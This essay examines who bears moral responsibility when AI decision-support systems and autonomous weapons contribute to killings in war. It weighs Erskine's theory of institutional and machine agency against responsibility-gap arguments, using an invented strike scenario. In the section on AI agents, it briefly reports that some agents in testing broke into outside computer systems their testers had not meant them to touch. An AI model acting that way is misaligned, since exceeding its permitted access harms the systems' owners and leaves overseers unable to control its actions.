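# Confusing human, institutional and machine agency in war, and what it does to responsibility

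## The kinds of agent in war and what it means to hold them responsible

Individual people shape decisions to use force in war, as do organisations such as armies, ministries and the firms that supply them. Increasingly, so does artificial intelligence (AI) software that sifts intelligence and proposes targets. People can have duties and deserve blame, and a growing number of theorists hold that organisations can too. Present AI systems cannot, although their output helps determine who gets attacked. Soldiers, officials and the public often lose track of these differences, and then expect restraint from a machine or blame a junior officer for a policy she never set. In *AI and the future of IR* (2024), on the field of International Relations (IR), Toni Erskine, an international politics scholar at the Australian National University, gave the name "misplaced responsibility" to assigning a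 duty or blame to something that cannot bear it. Her account of who can bear it is a good place to start, though parts of it are contested.

In an invented example, a defence ministry buys a program that ranks houses by how likely they are to shelter an enemy command post. The program ranks one house near the top because dozens of phones are there every evening. An analyst has five minutes to review the file and sends it to a commander, who has forty other files to clear and approves the strike. It kills nine neighbours, who had been going to the house to charge their phones because it had the only working generator on the street.

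Afterwards the analyst, the commander, the ministry and the supplier all agree that the program got it wrong. The analyst points out that the ministry chose the five-minute limit. The commander relied on the analyst, and the ministry relied on the supplier's tests. The supplier had run those tests in a city with steady electricity and had said so in the manual.

### Agents, patients and causes

A moral agent is an entity that can understand duties, reflect on its reasons and act on them, so others can assign it duties and blame it when it fails to meet them. The word "moral" does not imply praise here. A war criminal is a moral agent, since it would otherwise make no sense to condemn him. A moral patient is an entity to which others owe duties for its own sake. Most adults are both, while an infant is a patient but not yet an agent.

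Organisations, on Erskine's view, are agents but not patients. A state can owe duties and do wrong, but it cannot suffer, and nobody owes it anything for its own sake. Punishing a state is awkward because sanctions hurt its people, who can suffer and are owed duties for their own sake. The philosopher Vinit Haksar (1998) observed in *Collectives and moral agency* that even God could not send the International Monetary Fund to hell. Blaming an organisation has to mean something other than wanting it to suffer, perhaps reforming it, shaming it in public or breaking it up.

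The ranking program is neither agent nor patient, but people mistake machines for both. Erskine retells the story of a mine-clearing robot, shaped like a stick insect, that lost a leg with every mine it set off and kept dragging itself forward on the rest. The colonel in charge stopped the test because he found it inhumane. He was treating a crude machine as a patient, and Erskine worries that people will as readily credit cleverer machines with agency.

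The program still helped to cause the deaths, because no one would have looked at that house without its ranking. But the power cuts also helped to cause them, and so did the neighbour who lent out his generator. Investigators can use causal contribution to decide where to look, but they can't tell from it alone whom to blame. Legal liability is a separate question of whom a court can punish or order to pay. The law sometimes makes a company pay for harm that was nobody's fault, or protects a state that was plainly at fault.

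### Before the act and after it

Erskine's *Coalitions of the Willing and Responsibilities to Protect* (2014), an earlier article on humanitarian intervention, distinguishes prospective responsibility, the duties an agent has before an event, from retrospective responsibility, the praise or blame it earns afterwards. The ministry had a duty before the strike to find out whether the program worked in a city with power cuts, and people can now ask whether it tried.

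The two senses depend on each other. An entity that could never have had a duty cannot have failed in it, so it makes no sense to blame the program for carelessness. People made the same kind of error before they made it about software. Erskine quotes two United Nations secretaries-general. Ban Ki-moon said that "the international community" had a responsibility to stop the killing in Syria, and Kofi Annan held it guilty of omission in Rwanda. Erskine points out that the international community has no way of deciding or doing anything. Assigning it a duty therefore leaves no one with the duty, and the governments that could have acted can join in the regret rather than take the blame.

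To be blameworthy for a particular harm, a moral agent must also have had the means to act differently and the freedom to use them. Erskine gives the example of a soldier forced at gunpoint to shoot a civilian. The analyst was far less constrained than that, but she had much less chance to act differently than the officials who settled on five minutes, so her share of the blame should be smaller than theirs.

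"Responsibility" has another sense that matters for any weapon an army will use again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005, revised 2022) explains that philosophers who write about "forward-looking" collective responsibility usually mean the duty to repair a harm and prevent the next one. An agent can have that duty without having been at fault. The ministry might show that its mistake was honest and still have to fix the program.

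### When an organisation is an agent

It may seem odd to treat the ministry as an agent at all, when it could just be a building full of them. Erskine's 2014 article lists five conditions that a group has to meet to be what she calls an institutional moral agent:

1. It has a corporate identity, something more than the sum of its members' identities. The ministry signed the contract for the program, and no official in it did so on his own account.
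2. It has a decision-making structure that can commit it to a course which some or all of its members would not have chosen. The 2024 article adds that this structure must let the group reflect on its reasons and evaluate them.
3. It has the means to turn decisions into action, such as budgets, orders and a chain of command.
4. It has an identity over time, so that it can take on a duty under one minister and answer for it under the next.
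5. It conceives of itself as a unit. A label that outsiders stick on it won't do.

A functioning state meets all five. It has codified procedures for making policy, its laws bind the people who voted against them, it has an army and a treasury, and it can hold an inquiry and rewrite its rules. Erskine counts most states, transnational companies and non-governmental organisations as institutional moral agents, so both the ministry and the supplier in the example qualify. She excludes failed states, whose decision procedures have collapsed.

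She also leaves out the "coalition of the willing", a temporary group of states that join up for one purpose, as the United States and its partners did to invade Iraq in 2003. A coalition easily meets the fifth condition, since its members have chosen to act together, but it does badly on the others. People care a great deal about exactly which states belong to it, which suggests that it has little identity beyond its membership. It decides by bargaining, cannot bind a member that disagrees, and relies on each member to carry out its own part. It also usually forms in response to a crisis, so it does not yet exist when someone needs to have the duty to respond.

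The philosopher Stephanie Collins disputes this in *Are "Coalitions of the Willing" Moral Agents?* (2014), a reply to Erskine in Ethics & International Affairs. In her example, the United States, Saudi Arabia and Turkey intervene in Syria and must agree on an officer to lead. Each state has a different first choice, but all three rank General Texas second. They appoint him, and his careless orders kill a great many people. Each state can truthfully say that it would have chosen someone else, so Collins concludes that the coalition made the decision and is to blame. Some might object that the choice did not legally bind the coalition's members. She answers that a theory of agency should guide the law, because if the theory deferred to the law instead, anyone could be held to account under it. To the objection that bargaining is too informal, she replies that states bargain over their own laws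 all the time.

Collins is right about formality, at least. NATO decides by consensus, and Erskine accepts that it may qualify as an agent. Chris Brown of the London School of Economics had argued years earlier that coalitions can have "informal" agency, according to a 2005 workshop report published by the Carnegie Council. But the General Texas case is weaker than it looks. Any of the three states could have blocked the appointment and none did, so blaming all three for accepting him accounts for most of what went wrong. A coalition more clearly lacks a standing way to ask later why it chose him and to change how it picks generals, because by then it has often dissolved. That capacity to learn matters most in Erskine's account when it is applied to war, because the same organisation orders thousands of strikes.

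A group's failure to meet the test does not excuse its members. Erskine borrows a case from the philosopher Virginia Held, in which three strangers find a man bleeding under a collapsed building. It would take all three to lift any of the beams. They argue over which to lift, and he dies. Held thought it might be unfair to blame them for failing to lift a beam, but fair to blame each for failing to settle on a way of deciding. Erskine applies this to states, which can have a duty to organise when none of them can act alone. The same reasoning would apply to offices inside a ministry if none of them could have tested the program alone and none arranged for anyone to test it.

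### The objection that only individuals act

Many philosophers deny that groups can be responsible as groups. Max Weber argued that groups cannot think or form intentions as individuals do, and so there are no genuinely collective actions. In 1948, H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous". R. S. Downie makes the most careful case, arguing that blame requires a faulty moral choice and that only individuals make moral choices. On this view, "the ministry is to blame" is either shorthand for blaming certain officials or a way of letting them off. The second possibility is a serious worry, because a ministry can accept full responsibility for a disaster without anyone in it losing a promotion.

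The usual replies start from language. David Cooper noted that a club or a nation survives a complete change of members, so what is true of it can't be deduced from facts about any particular people. Peter French pointed to things that only groups can do, like passing an amendment. Waging war is another. A pilot drops a bomb and a minister signs an order, but neither wages a war. A list of everything such people did would still leave out the offices, rules and orders that made their acts parts of one war. Erskine concludes that war is necessarily a corporate act, and that a theory limited to individual agents cannot even describe it.

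The linguistic argument proves less than French wanted. A crowd can disperse and a single person can't, but nobody thinks this makes a crowd a moral agent. The example shows that some facts are about groups. Showing that a group can be blamed takes a further argument, and Erskine's second condition provides a better basis for it. Suppose the five-minute limit was a compromise, which no one had proposed, between an operations branch that wanted two minutes and a legal office that wanted thirty. Stephen Sverdlik, a critic of collective responsibility, held that it is unfair to blame people for results they did not intend. By that principle, every official in the ministry may turn out to be innocent, leaving no one responsible for a policy that predictably got people killed. The individualist can accept that result or look for someone who should have foreseen the deaths and objected. Sometimes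 there will be such a person, but when there isn't, blaming the ministry seems more accurate than blaming no one.

In Erskine's account, moral agency exists at several levels at once, so blaming the ministry does not reduce the commander's responsibility for their own actions.

One objection to Erskine's view is Matthew Baddorf's argument that a mind needs consciousness, that collectives have none, and that they are therefore the wrong place to put accountability. Erskine replies in effect that moral agency doesn't require consciousness, so she cannot exclude software merely because it feels nothing. She excludes it because it lacks what she calls reflexive autonomy, the capacity to examine and revise its own reasons and goals. She calls a machine with this capacity a "synthetic moral agent", but no such machine exists.

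### What the machines do

The program in the example is a decision-support system. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe such systems as tools that give people information for a decision. A system may flag what is already in the data, predict what will happen next, or recommend an action, such as attacking a particular house. Militaries used decision-support software long before modern AI, but machine learning allows it to combine far more data than analysts could read.

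In 2012, the US Department of Defense defined an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. That wording may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive that governs such weapons. The definition is both narrower and wider than the popular idea of a killer robot. It excludes remotely piloted drones, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Some people would include landmines, which contain no AI.

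The important difference for responsibility between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems is what the human decides. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon chooses a type of target, an area and a length of time in advance, and may not know which object the weapon will hit or when. Someone who uses a decision-support system decides to attack a particular house on a particular night, but chooses it from a list the software put together. A false identification by the weapon leads directly to an attack unless something stops it, whereas the same error by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

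Debates about these weapons often distinguish a human "in the loop", who must authorise each attack, from one "on the loop", who supervises and can override the weapon. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, has a human in the loop. It can find and track a person on its own, but its operator has to type a password and then give a manual command before it fires. US policy does not require a human in the loop. The Department of Defense asks for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves much open to interpretation.

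A system can also switch between the two kinds. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has selected, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's category depends on configuration, rules of engagement and command as much as on hardware. Arguably, if the approving officer accepts every target on the list, people in a targeted house are no safer than they would be under an autonomous weapon.

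Most of the debate among governments has been about autonomous weapons. But *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), an analysis on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports that armed forces now use AI decision support mainly in planning, targeting and judging results, rather than in carrying out the attack itself. These are also the stages at which it is hardest to see who decided what.

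### From data to damage

Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm from military action, worked with the AI Now Institute on *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which lays out a fictional strike in six stages. The account is simplified and follows no particular army's procedure, but it shows how many decisions come before the most visible one.

Targeting begins with data such as satellite images, phone records, social media posts and camera footage. Someone has decided what to collect and how to label it. During surveillance, software looks for anything unusual and analysts monitor what it flags. In the Airwars story, the army starts tracking every phone that enters a disused community centre after unmarked trucks are seen there. Identification then attaches a name and a status to what the sensors have picked up. A man called Christo gets a risk score of seven out of ten, and the system classes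 anyone with seven or more as a member of the opposing army. The analyst did not choose that threshold. She may reject the rating, but she has three minutes to decide, and the posts that count against him are machine-translated.

Selection is the decision to attack this target with this weapon at this time. The strike carries out that decision. In the last stage, assessment, the military tries to find out what it hit and whom it killed, and compares that with what it expected. Without an honest assessment, nobody learns whether seven was the right threshold.

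Formal military doctrine divides the process differently. Blanchard and Bruun condense several national manuals into four phases: setting goals, identifying and listing targets, executing the mission, and assessing the attack. They add that in practice the phases overlap and repeat. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase. Decision-support systems can be used in any of them, though using them to set overall goals is still mostly an aspiration. The Airwars scheme has no stage for setting goals, which matters because that is when ministers and senior commanders decide what sort of war they are fighting and how much risk to civilians they will accept.

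International humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, applies throughout. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and to aim only at the latter. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps an armed force must take to avoid or minimize civilian harm. These duties fall on people and on the parties to the conflict. ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that the humans who use a system, rather than the system itself, must comply with the law.

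Saying that the program got it wrong can mislead people in two ways. It can lead them to mistake a machine for an agent, as the commander does if he treats the ranking as a colleague's considered judgement and feels that he has shared the decision with it. It can also make an institution's choices look like faults in the software. Here, the ministry bought a program untested in a city with power cuts and gave its analysts five minutes a file. Blaming only the commander also obscures the ministry's responsibility. If investigators find that he approved the file, discipline him and close the case, the five-minute limit stays in force.

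## Why present AI systems are not moral agents, and whether that leaves a gap

Erskine thinks the ministry can be at fault but its ranking program can't, because only the ministry can examine and revise its own reasons and goals. If she is right, some killings in war may be nobody's fault. Some philosophers think a weapon could be independent enough that its makers and users wouldn't be to blame for the people it killed, even though the weapon couldn't be blamed either.

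### The kind of autonomy that counts

Erskine's argument has five steps:

1. A moral agent must be able to deliberate, to reflect on its reasons and to act on the result.
2. Organisations can do all of this without consciousness or emotion. A moral agent therefore needs neither, and a machine's lack of them does not rule it out.
3. Machines can already process information, select a course of action and carry it out. What they lack is autonomy, the capacity to act on reasons of their own.
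4. Working without human input is not enough for this. A machine would have to be able to evaluate and revise the code that guides it, so that it could genuinely choose to act otherwise. Its autonomy would have to be reflexive rather than "merely reactive".
5. No current machine can do this. The plans it carries out still belong to the people who design, program and operate it, and so does the blame.

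Erskine's example of weak autonomy is the Phalanx, a gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. It searches by radar, identifies threats, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has destroyed them, all without a sailor's help. But it can't consider whether it ought to defend the ship. Erskine also distinguishes autonomy from freedom. A soldier acting at gunpoint has lost her freedom but not her autonomy, because she can still see that the order is wrong. The Phalanx lacks this kind of autonomy even though nobody is constraining it.

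The word "autonomous" has encouraged people to confuse these things. In *The Soldier's Share*, Kevin Schieman borrows the political theorist Heather Roff's distinction between the Greek *autonomos*, which meant self-governing, and *exousia*, which meant a power or authority to act that one party can delegate to another. A navy delegates the task of shooting down missiles to the Phalanx, and can take it back. Schieman concludes that responsibility stays with whoever delegates, since they are the ones who can judge what the machine is fit to do.

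The step about organisations is the one most open to attack. A ministry has no consciousness of its own, but its members do. When it reflects on a bad strike, some of the reflecting is done by officials who know what it is to lose a child. Ministries may therefore show only that a group of conscious people can be an agent without a collective mind, and leave open whether something with no conscious parts could be one. Seumas Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, takes a more demanding view. He argues that AI systems care about nothing and nobody and cannot recognise innocence or mercy, so they cannot respond to moral reasons as moral reasons, whatever they do in practice. If Miller is right, machines are further from moral agency than Erskine supposes. That would count against her openness to future machines being moral agents, but not against her verdict on present ones.

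### Trained models and AI agents

Erskine's 2024 article describes the actions of intelligent machines as "precisely programmed". That suits the Phalanx but not machine learning, for reasons that Andreas Matthias of the University of Kassel explained in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Engineers train a neural network by showing it examples and gradually adjusting the strength of its internal connections until its output matches the examples, rather than by writing the rules it follows. A network can learn to make distinctions that its trainers could not have put into words. Researchers have since found ways to read some of what a network has stored, though nobody programmed it in. Erskine herself warns that machine learning is opaque and often unpredictable, which is hard to reconcile with "precisely programmed". If her case depended on the phrase, it would fail for most of the AI systems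 that an army might now buy.

The argument depends on the demand that a machine be able to revise the code that guides it, but taken literally this demand is too easy to meet. Matthias describes lift software for office towers that learns by trial and error and changes its own parameters as it runs. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, it would learn to leave idle lifts waiting there, and it would have to unlearn this when the conference ended. The software revises itself, but no one would call it a moral agent. It can't revise its aim of keeping waiting times short, or consider whether a fire crew should matter more than a conference delegate. Reflexive autonomy therefore has to mean the capacity to examine one's aims, not just to get better at achieving them.

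AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out long tasks, make this line harder to draw. Agents in 2026 set their own sub-goals, drop the ones that fail and can write out reasons for and against their next step. Developers have reported that some agents, during testing, broke into outside computer systems that the testers had not meant them to touch. Nobody programmed them to do this. But attacking a system because it helps with a task is mainly evidence of resourcefulness, and does not show that the agent has considered whether the task is worth doing.

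Some systems also refuse tasks and give moral reasons for refusing. People get most of their reasons from upbringing, so the fact that a system got its reasons from training doesn't show that it is only imitating. Better evidence of moral agency would be that the system's stated reasons govern its behaviour, even when no one is checking, and that it can correct its standards when it finds them mistaken, without a developer retraining it. Nobody has convincingly shown all of this for a current system.

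Erskine's argument risks a double standard. She counts it as reflection when a state holds an inquiry and rewrites its rules, and an agent that keeps notes on its failures and changes how it works is doing something similar on a small scale. If the outward function is enough for a ministry, it is not obvious why it shouldn't be enough for software. She could ask more of the software, but then she would have to explain why ministries face a lower standard. The natural explanation, that ministries have people in them, undermines her claim that consciousness is irrelevant. Her conclusion that present AI systems are not moral agents therefore holds for 2026, but it is a judgement about the evidence and could change. It does not follow simply from the fact that people build and program computers. She would probably accept this, since she calls it an empirical question whether a machine qualifies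 and says that the answer needs reassessing as the technology develops. A program that ranks houses clearly does not qualify, because it has no way even to represent the question of whether to bomb them.

### Moral agency without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders reject the question of what goes on inside a machine. They count a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without a direct prompt from outside, and can change the rules by which it does so. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can do moral good or harm. The lift software plausibly meets the conditions for agency, and it would also be a moral agent if someone put it in charge of bombs. Floridi and Sanders call such a system accountable, meaning that it is the source of the harm and that people may correct, disconnect or delete it,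 but they don't claim that it would be responsible in the way a person is.

This view is attractive because it avoids a possibly endless argument about minds and directs attention to what needs fixing, even when no human meant any harm. But critics can accept almost all of it and still deny that machines are moral agents. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, replied that computers belong to the moral world because they carry the intentions of those who make and use them, but are not agents in it because they form no intention to act. Miller describes machines that select among options, correct their course by feedback and act independently of their operators, but he assigns them only causal responsibility, the same category in which he places volcanoes.

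In *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Reasoning*, Kaurin and Hart (2020) place AI on a continuum with swords and chariots, which are clearly tools, and conclude that AI is also an instrument of war. On its own, the continuum is weak support for that conclusion, because infants and adults also lie on a continuum and only the adults are moral agents.

The dispute is partly about words. Deleting a faulty program is a repair, like fixing a faulty bridge, and involves no blame. Calling either one accountable might not matter in most settings, but in war it can do damage, because an officer who hears that a program is accountable may think he has less to answer for. Erskine argues that sharing an act with others doesn't reduce anyone's duty, even when the others are moral agents, and that the officer can't share a duty with something unable to bear one.

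### Expecting a future machine to hold back as people do

Erskine also warns of a possible error about synthetic moral agents, which do not yet exist. If engineers built one, people might assume that it would show restraint in war for the same reasons that human soldiers do, and she thinks they would have no grounds for this.

Soldiers sometimes spare an enemy because they recognise a fellow human being, because their comrades or the world would condemn them otherwise, or because they hope for the same treatment if captured. On Erskine's account, a machine made of silicon and software would have no fellow-feeling with a human enemy and no place in the social roles that make condemnation matter. It would not fear pain either, so it would gain nothing by keeping rules that limit suffering. We accept a duty to minimise suffering because we know what suffering is like. The machine might fully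 understand the rule against killing civilians and still see no reason to follow it.

The point about reciprocity seems the least secure. A machine with goals has a reason to avoid destruction even if destruction wouldn't hurt, because it could no longer pursue those goals, and an enemy could use this to bargain with it. States feel no pain either, and they have often treated prisoners decently to get their own soldiers back. Erskine's claim that algorithms embody a static snapshot of their makers' norms is also out of date, now that developers keep retraining models on new human writing. The point about empathy is stronger, since a system can learn everything people have written about pity without being moved by any of it. But as Erskine acknowledges, a machine without emotions would not hate the enemy or be tempted to take revenge on a village.

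The American roboticist Ronald Arkin sees this last point as a reason to build such weapons. He proposed a robot whose software contains the laws of war as constraints. A component he called an ethical governor checks each planned attack and blocks any that would break those laws. A robot with no fear for its life could also wait to see whether the figure in the doorway is armed. The report on the design, quoted in Slashdot's *Examining the Ethical Implications of Robots in War*, describes "the beginnings of an ethical robotic warfighter" but acknowledges that the work is very preliminary. According to Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Arkin's case for using such a weapon is consequentialist, because it treats deployment as justified so long as fewer people die than human troops would have killed.

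Erskine thinks that proposals to make weapons both autonomous and moral border on "conceptual incoherence". If the machine stays within the limits its programmers set, it isn't autonomous in the sense that matters. If it is autonomous in that sense, it could choose to violate those limits, so nobody can count on it to behave well. This is a fair objection to the phrase "ethical warfighter", but much of it doesn't affect Arkin's design, which needs the robot only to obey. An obedient robot that killed fewer civilians would still be worth having, even if it deserved no credit for it. Arkin would make the future-agent error only if he relied on the robot to want to behave well, and the governor is there so that he doesn't have to.

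A better objection, from Miller, is that the constraints can't be written down. A programmer can't give a machine the concept of an innocent person, so she has to substitute something that sensors can detect. Miller's example is an order to shoot only at two-legged figures who carry weapons, wear light blue uniforms and stand well away from other two-legged figures. A civilian guard in light blue would fit that description, as would a soldier trying to surrender with a rifle still on his back. Proportionality is even harder to specify, because it requires a judgement about how much a military gain is worth. War, unlike chess, has no fixed rules and no board that both sides can see. Miller thinks machines will probably never match the discretionary judgements of competent commanders.

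He may be too pessimistic about simple settings. Schieman describes the US Navy's Captor, a mine from the late 1970s that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. In a war with the Soviet Union, on a stretch of sea with few other vessels, that sound would have been a decent proxy for a lawful target. In peacetime it would not have been, and the mine had no way to detect whether there was a war, so people had to judge that before they laid it.

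Whether robots would kill fewer civilians is an empirical question, and specialists have mostly answered it with estimates. Arkin expects that robots would, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey expects that they wouldn't. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who has long opposed such weapons, reviews two rounds of argument between Arkin and his critics in *Robots and Respect*. Sparrow's best-known objection would apply even if Arkin were right about civilian deaths.

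### The case for a responsibility gap

Matthias begins with the ordinary rule that people are responsible for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. A manufacturer tells the operator how a machine will behave, usually in a manual, which gives the operator control. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the maker is to blame, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

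A learning machine upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a rover on Mars that records what each kind of ground looks like and how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. It drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted partly on experience it gained after landing. More careful programming would not remove the problem, because a system that learns by trial and error must make errors to learn. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them, and he calls this the responsibility gap. He argues that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or live with the gap.

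In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the argument to war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The machine did not malfunction, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should face trial when an AI system does it.

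He considers the programmers first. They would be to blame if they had been careless. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon could sometimes attack the wrong targets, the buyer took on that risk. More fundamentally, a machine that learns will make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for the actions of children who have left home.

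That suggests blaming the commanding officer who sent the aircraft. Armies prefer this answer, and it works for artillery, since an officer who orders a barrage accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow doubts that it works for a truly autonomous weapon, because the officer's orders influence the weapon but don't determine what it attacks. The more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choice.

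Holding a machine responsible would require being able to punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to sympathy or remorse. Without such suffering, destroying the machine or shutting it away would not count as punishment. If the machine could suffer in this way, it would be a moral person, and losing it in battle would be as grave as losing a soldier, so armies would gain nothing by sending it in a soldier's place.

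Sparrow compares such weapons with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but can't be fully responsible for what they do. He argues that someone must be able to answer for every deliberate killing in a war, because killing people when no one can answer for it treats them like vermin, and their families are entitled to know who did it and why. He allows for the occasional accident, but thinks it is unethical to use a weapon that typically leaves no one to answer for its killings. An army could always insist on blaming the officer, which would avoid the injustice to the dead but be unjust to the officer.

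Sparrow's argument covers fewer machines than its reputation suggests. He says that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like other long-range weapons that may go astray, and raised no new problem. He finds a responsibility gap only for machines that are well beyond the Phalanx but are not yet moral agents. An AI agent that sets its own sub-goals is closer to such a machine than anything he could have examined. He does extend the worry to decision support, asking whether we can still blame a fighter pilot who relied on a display to tell friend from foe if the display was wrong.

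Sparrow also leaves out the army that bought the weapon and the state that went to war with it, and considers only the programmers, the commander and the machine. If Erskine is right about organisations, Sparrow has ruled out the individuals and the machine without considering the body most able to test the weapon or decide not to use it. His test of punishment would presumably exclude organisations too, since they can't suffer, but people blame organisations in other ways.

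### Answering for the risk

Simpson and Müller think that Sparrow draws the wrong lesson from child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in northern Uganda and armed them, and Kony and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for the killings those children committed. Handing a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it is negligent, even if that person is nearly competent. An adult who gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home is negligent in the same way. Simpson and Müller hold that anyone who deploys a nearly autonomous robot is responsible for its unjust killings, and that those responsible usually include senior officers and politicians.

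Simpson and Müller do find a gap, though a different one. Suppose a bridge with a five-ton limit collapses under a seven-ton truck. The driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, she is to blame, and probably the inspector is too. But if everyone did their job and the bridge falls in a once-in-300-years flood, the deaths are nobody's fault, because the money needed to make it survive such a flood was better spent elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the degree of reliability that morality or law requires of a system its "tolerance level". They think an army could, in principle, permissibly use a robot that attacked one civilian for every hundred combatants, if no better robot were feasible and human soldiers would have done worse. Nobody would be to blame for the civilians' deaths, although those deaths would still infringe their rights.

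The obvious objection is that the robot's owners have moved the danger from their own soldiers to the other side's civilians. Simpson and Müller answer with arithmetic, partly taken from the philosopher James Lenman. They imagine 20 million people, each facing a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, and compare three ways of reducing the total risk.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
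| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| Halve the risk for everyone | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| Put more of the risk on a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Remove the risk for half and lower it for the rest | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

Putting more of the risk on a minority saves more lives than halving it for everyone, but it makes a million people five times more likely to die for the benefit of the others, and they could reasonably object. Under the last policy, some people gain more than others, but nobody is worse off than before. Simpson and Müller argue that using robots would resemble the last policy if the risk of unjust death for enemy civilians were lower than with an all-human force and as low as the technology allows. They add that governments have a duty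 to regulate the weapons so that both conditions are met.

Simpson and Müller's conclusion depends mostly on the comparison with an all-human force, which assumes that the same operations would go ahead either way. If robots made attacks cheaper, an army might launch many more of them. Enemy civilians could then face less danger in each attack but more over the whole war. If no commander would have sent soldiers, the robot attack should be compared with no attack. The conclusion is therefore sound only if someone counts total deaths as well as deaths per strike, and armies may be reluctant to do that.

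Sparrow holds that when an agent acts autonomously, on ends of its own, no one else can be responsible for what it does. Schieman objects that no soldier has ever acted autonomously by that standard, because soldiers fight for the ends of a political community. In Schieman's view, responsibility in war is always shared between those who kill and those who direct them.

Schieman's main case is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq. Green and three others left their post and raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, and Green shot her parents and six-year-old sister. He had earlier told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Green was responsible for the crime, but his superiors were also to blame for leaving him with a rifle when they had good reason to distrust him. Schieman thinks a commander is in the same position with a weapon whose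 moral limits are known. The officers who deployed Captor had to choose waters and times in which its crude test for a target would do little harm, and a commander can restrict a more advanced weapon in the same way.

This seems right for cases with warnings. It is less help with a weapon that had passed every reasonable test, where there was no warning like Green's conversation with the chaplain. Sparrow objected that blaming the commander would then be unfair, and Schieman replies, "so much the worse for fairness", meaning that command has always been a heavy burden. But an army that thinks this way will find it convenient to blame whichever officer was nearest.

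Miller spreads responsibility more widely. If politicians and commanders deploy a weapon that they know, or should know, is unpredictable, they are responsible when it kills unjustly. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. He also argues that control comes in degrees, so an unpredictable weapon is not necessarily out of control. An army can stop a weapon from learning during a mission, give it a small warhead and a short range, and use it only in trenches that civilians left long ago, and people can make each of these decisions well or badly.

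One might object that this still falls short of what Sparrow wanted, because deploying a weapon recklessly is a lesser wrong than deliberately bombing prisoners. Even after we blame everyone who delegated the task, there is less blame than a human pilot would have earned. Schieman calls the missing portion "the soldier's share". The objection has little force for present weapons, because a machine without reflexive autonomy did not decide to murder anyone in the sense in which a pilot does. If no murder took place, there is no murderer to find, and the people who took the risk are responsible for taking it. Matthias allows for this kind of responsibility in a footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without properly advertising its dangers, even if it could not have foreseen the particular breakdown. He treats this as a separate matter,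 but in war it is the main one, because armies choose weapons that endanger people who have no say in the choice.

### No one responsible, or no one found

It is easy to confuse the claim that no one is responsible for a death with the claim that no one can tell who is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that the more complex a system is, the harder it becomes to say who is responsible when it fails. It then presents Matthias's gap as if it were the same point, but Matthias was claiming that no one is responsible.

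A person or organisation is responsible for a death if they failed in a duty that bore on it, had the means and freedom to meet that duty, and either knew enough to meet it or were at fault for not knowing. There is a responsibility gap when blame seems warranted for a death but nobody meets all of these conditions. Responsibility is hidden when somebody does meet them, but investigators or the public can't identify who, or have settled on the wrong person. In either case, the lack of a culprit doesn't mean that nobody owes anything. Simpson and Müller point out that a drug company may owe compensation for the side effects of a drug that it was right to sell.

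The two require different evidence. Evidence of hidden responsibility would include warnings that someone ignored, tests that someone skipped, and thresholds or deadlines that someone chose without checking their effects. A single email can be enough to show it. The invented strike on the house with the generator is plainly a case of hidden responsibility, because the supplier's manual disclosed the limits of its tests, so anyone at the ministry who read it had a reason to run more.

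A gap is much harder to establish. Investigators would need fairly complete records from the army and its suppliers, and would have to find that everyone took reasonable precautions. Independent engineers would have to agree that no feasible test would have revealed the fault. Investigators would also have to examine organisations, because a ministry may be at fault for how it divided the work even if every official did their part. If an army keeps the records to itself and reports that it found no one to blame, this is hardly evidence for a gap, since it would report the same thing if someone were to blame and it preferred not to say so.

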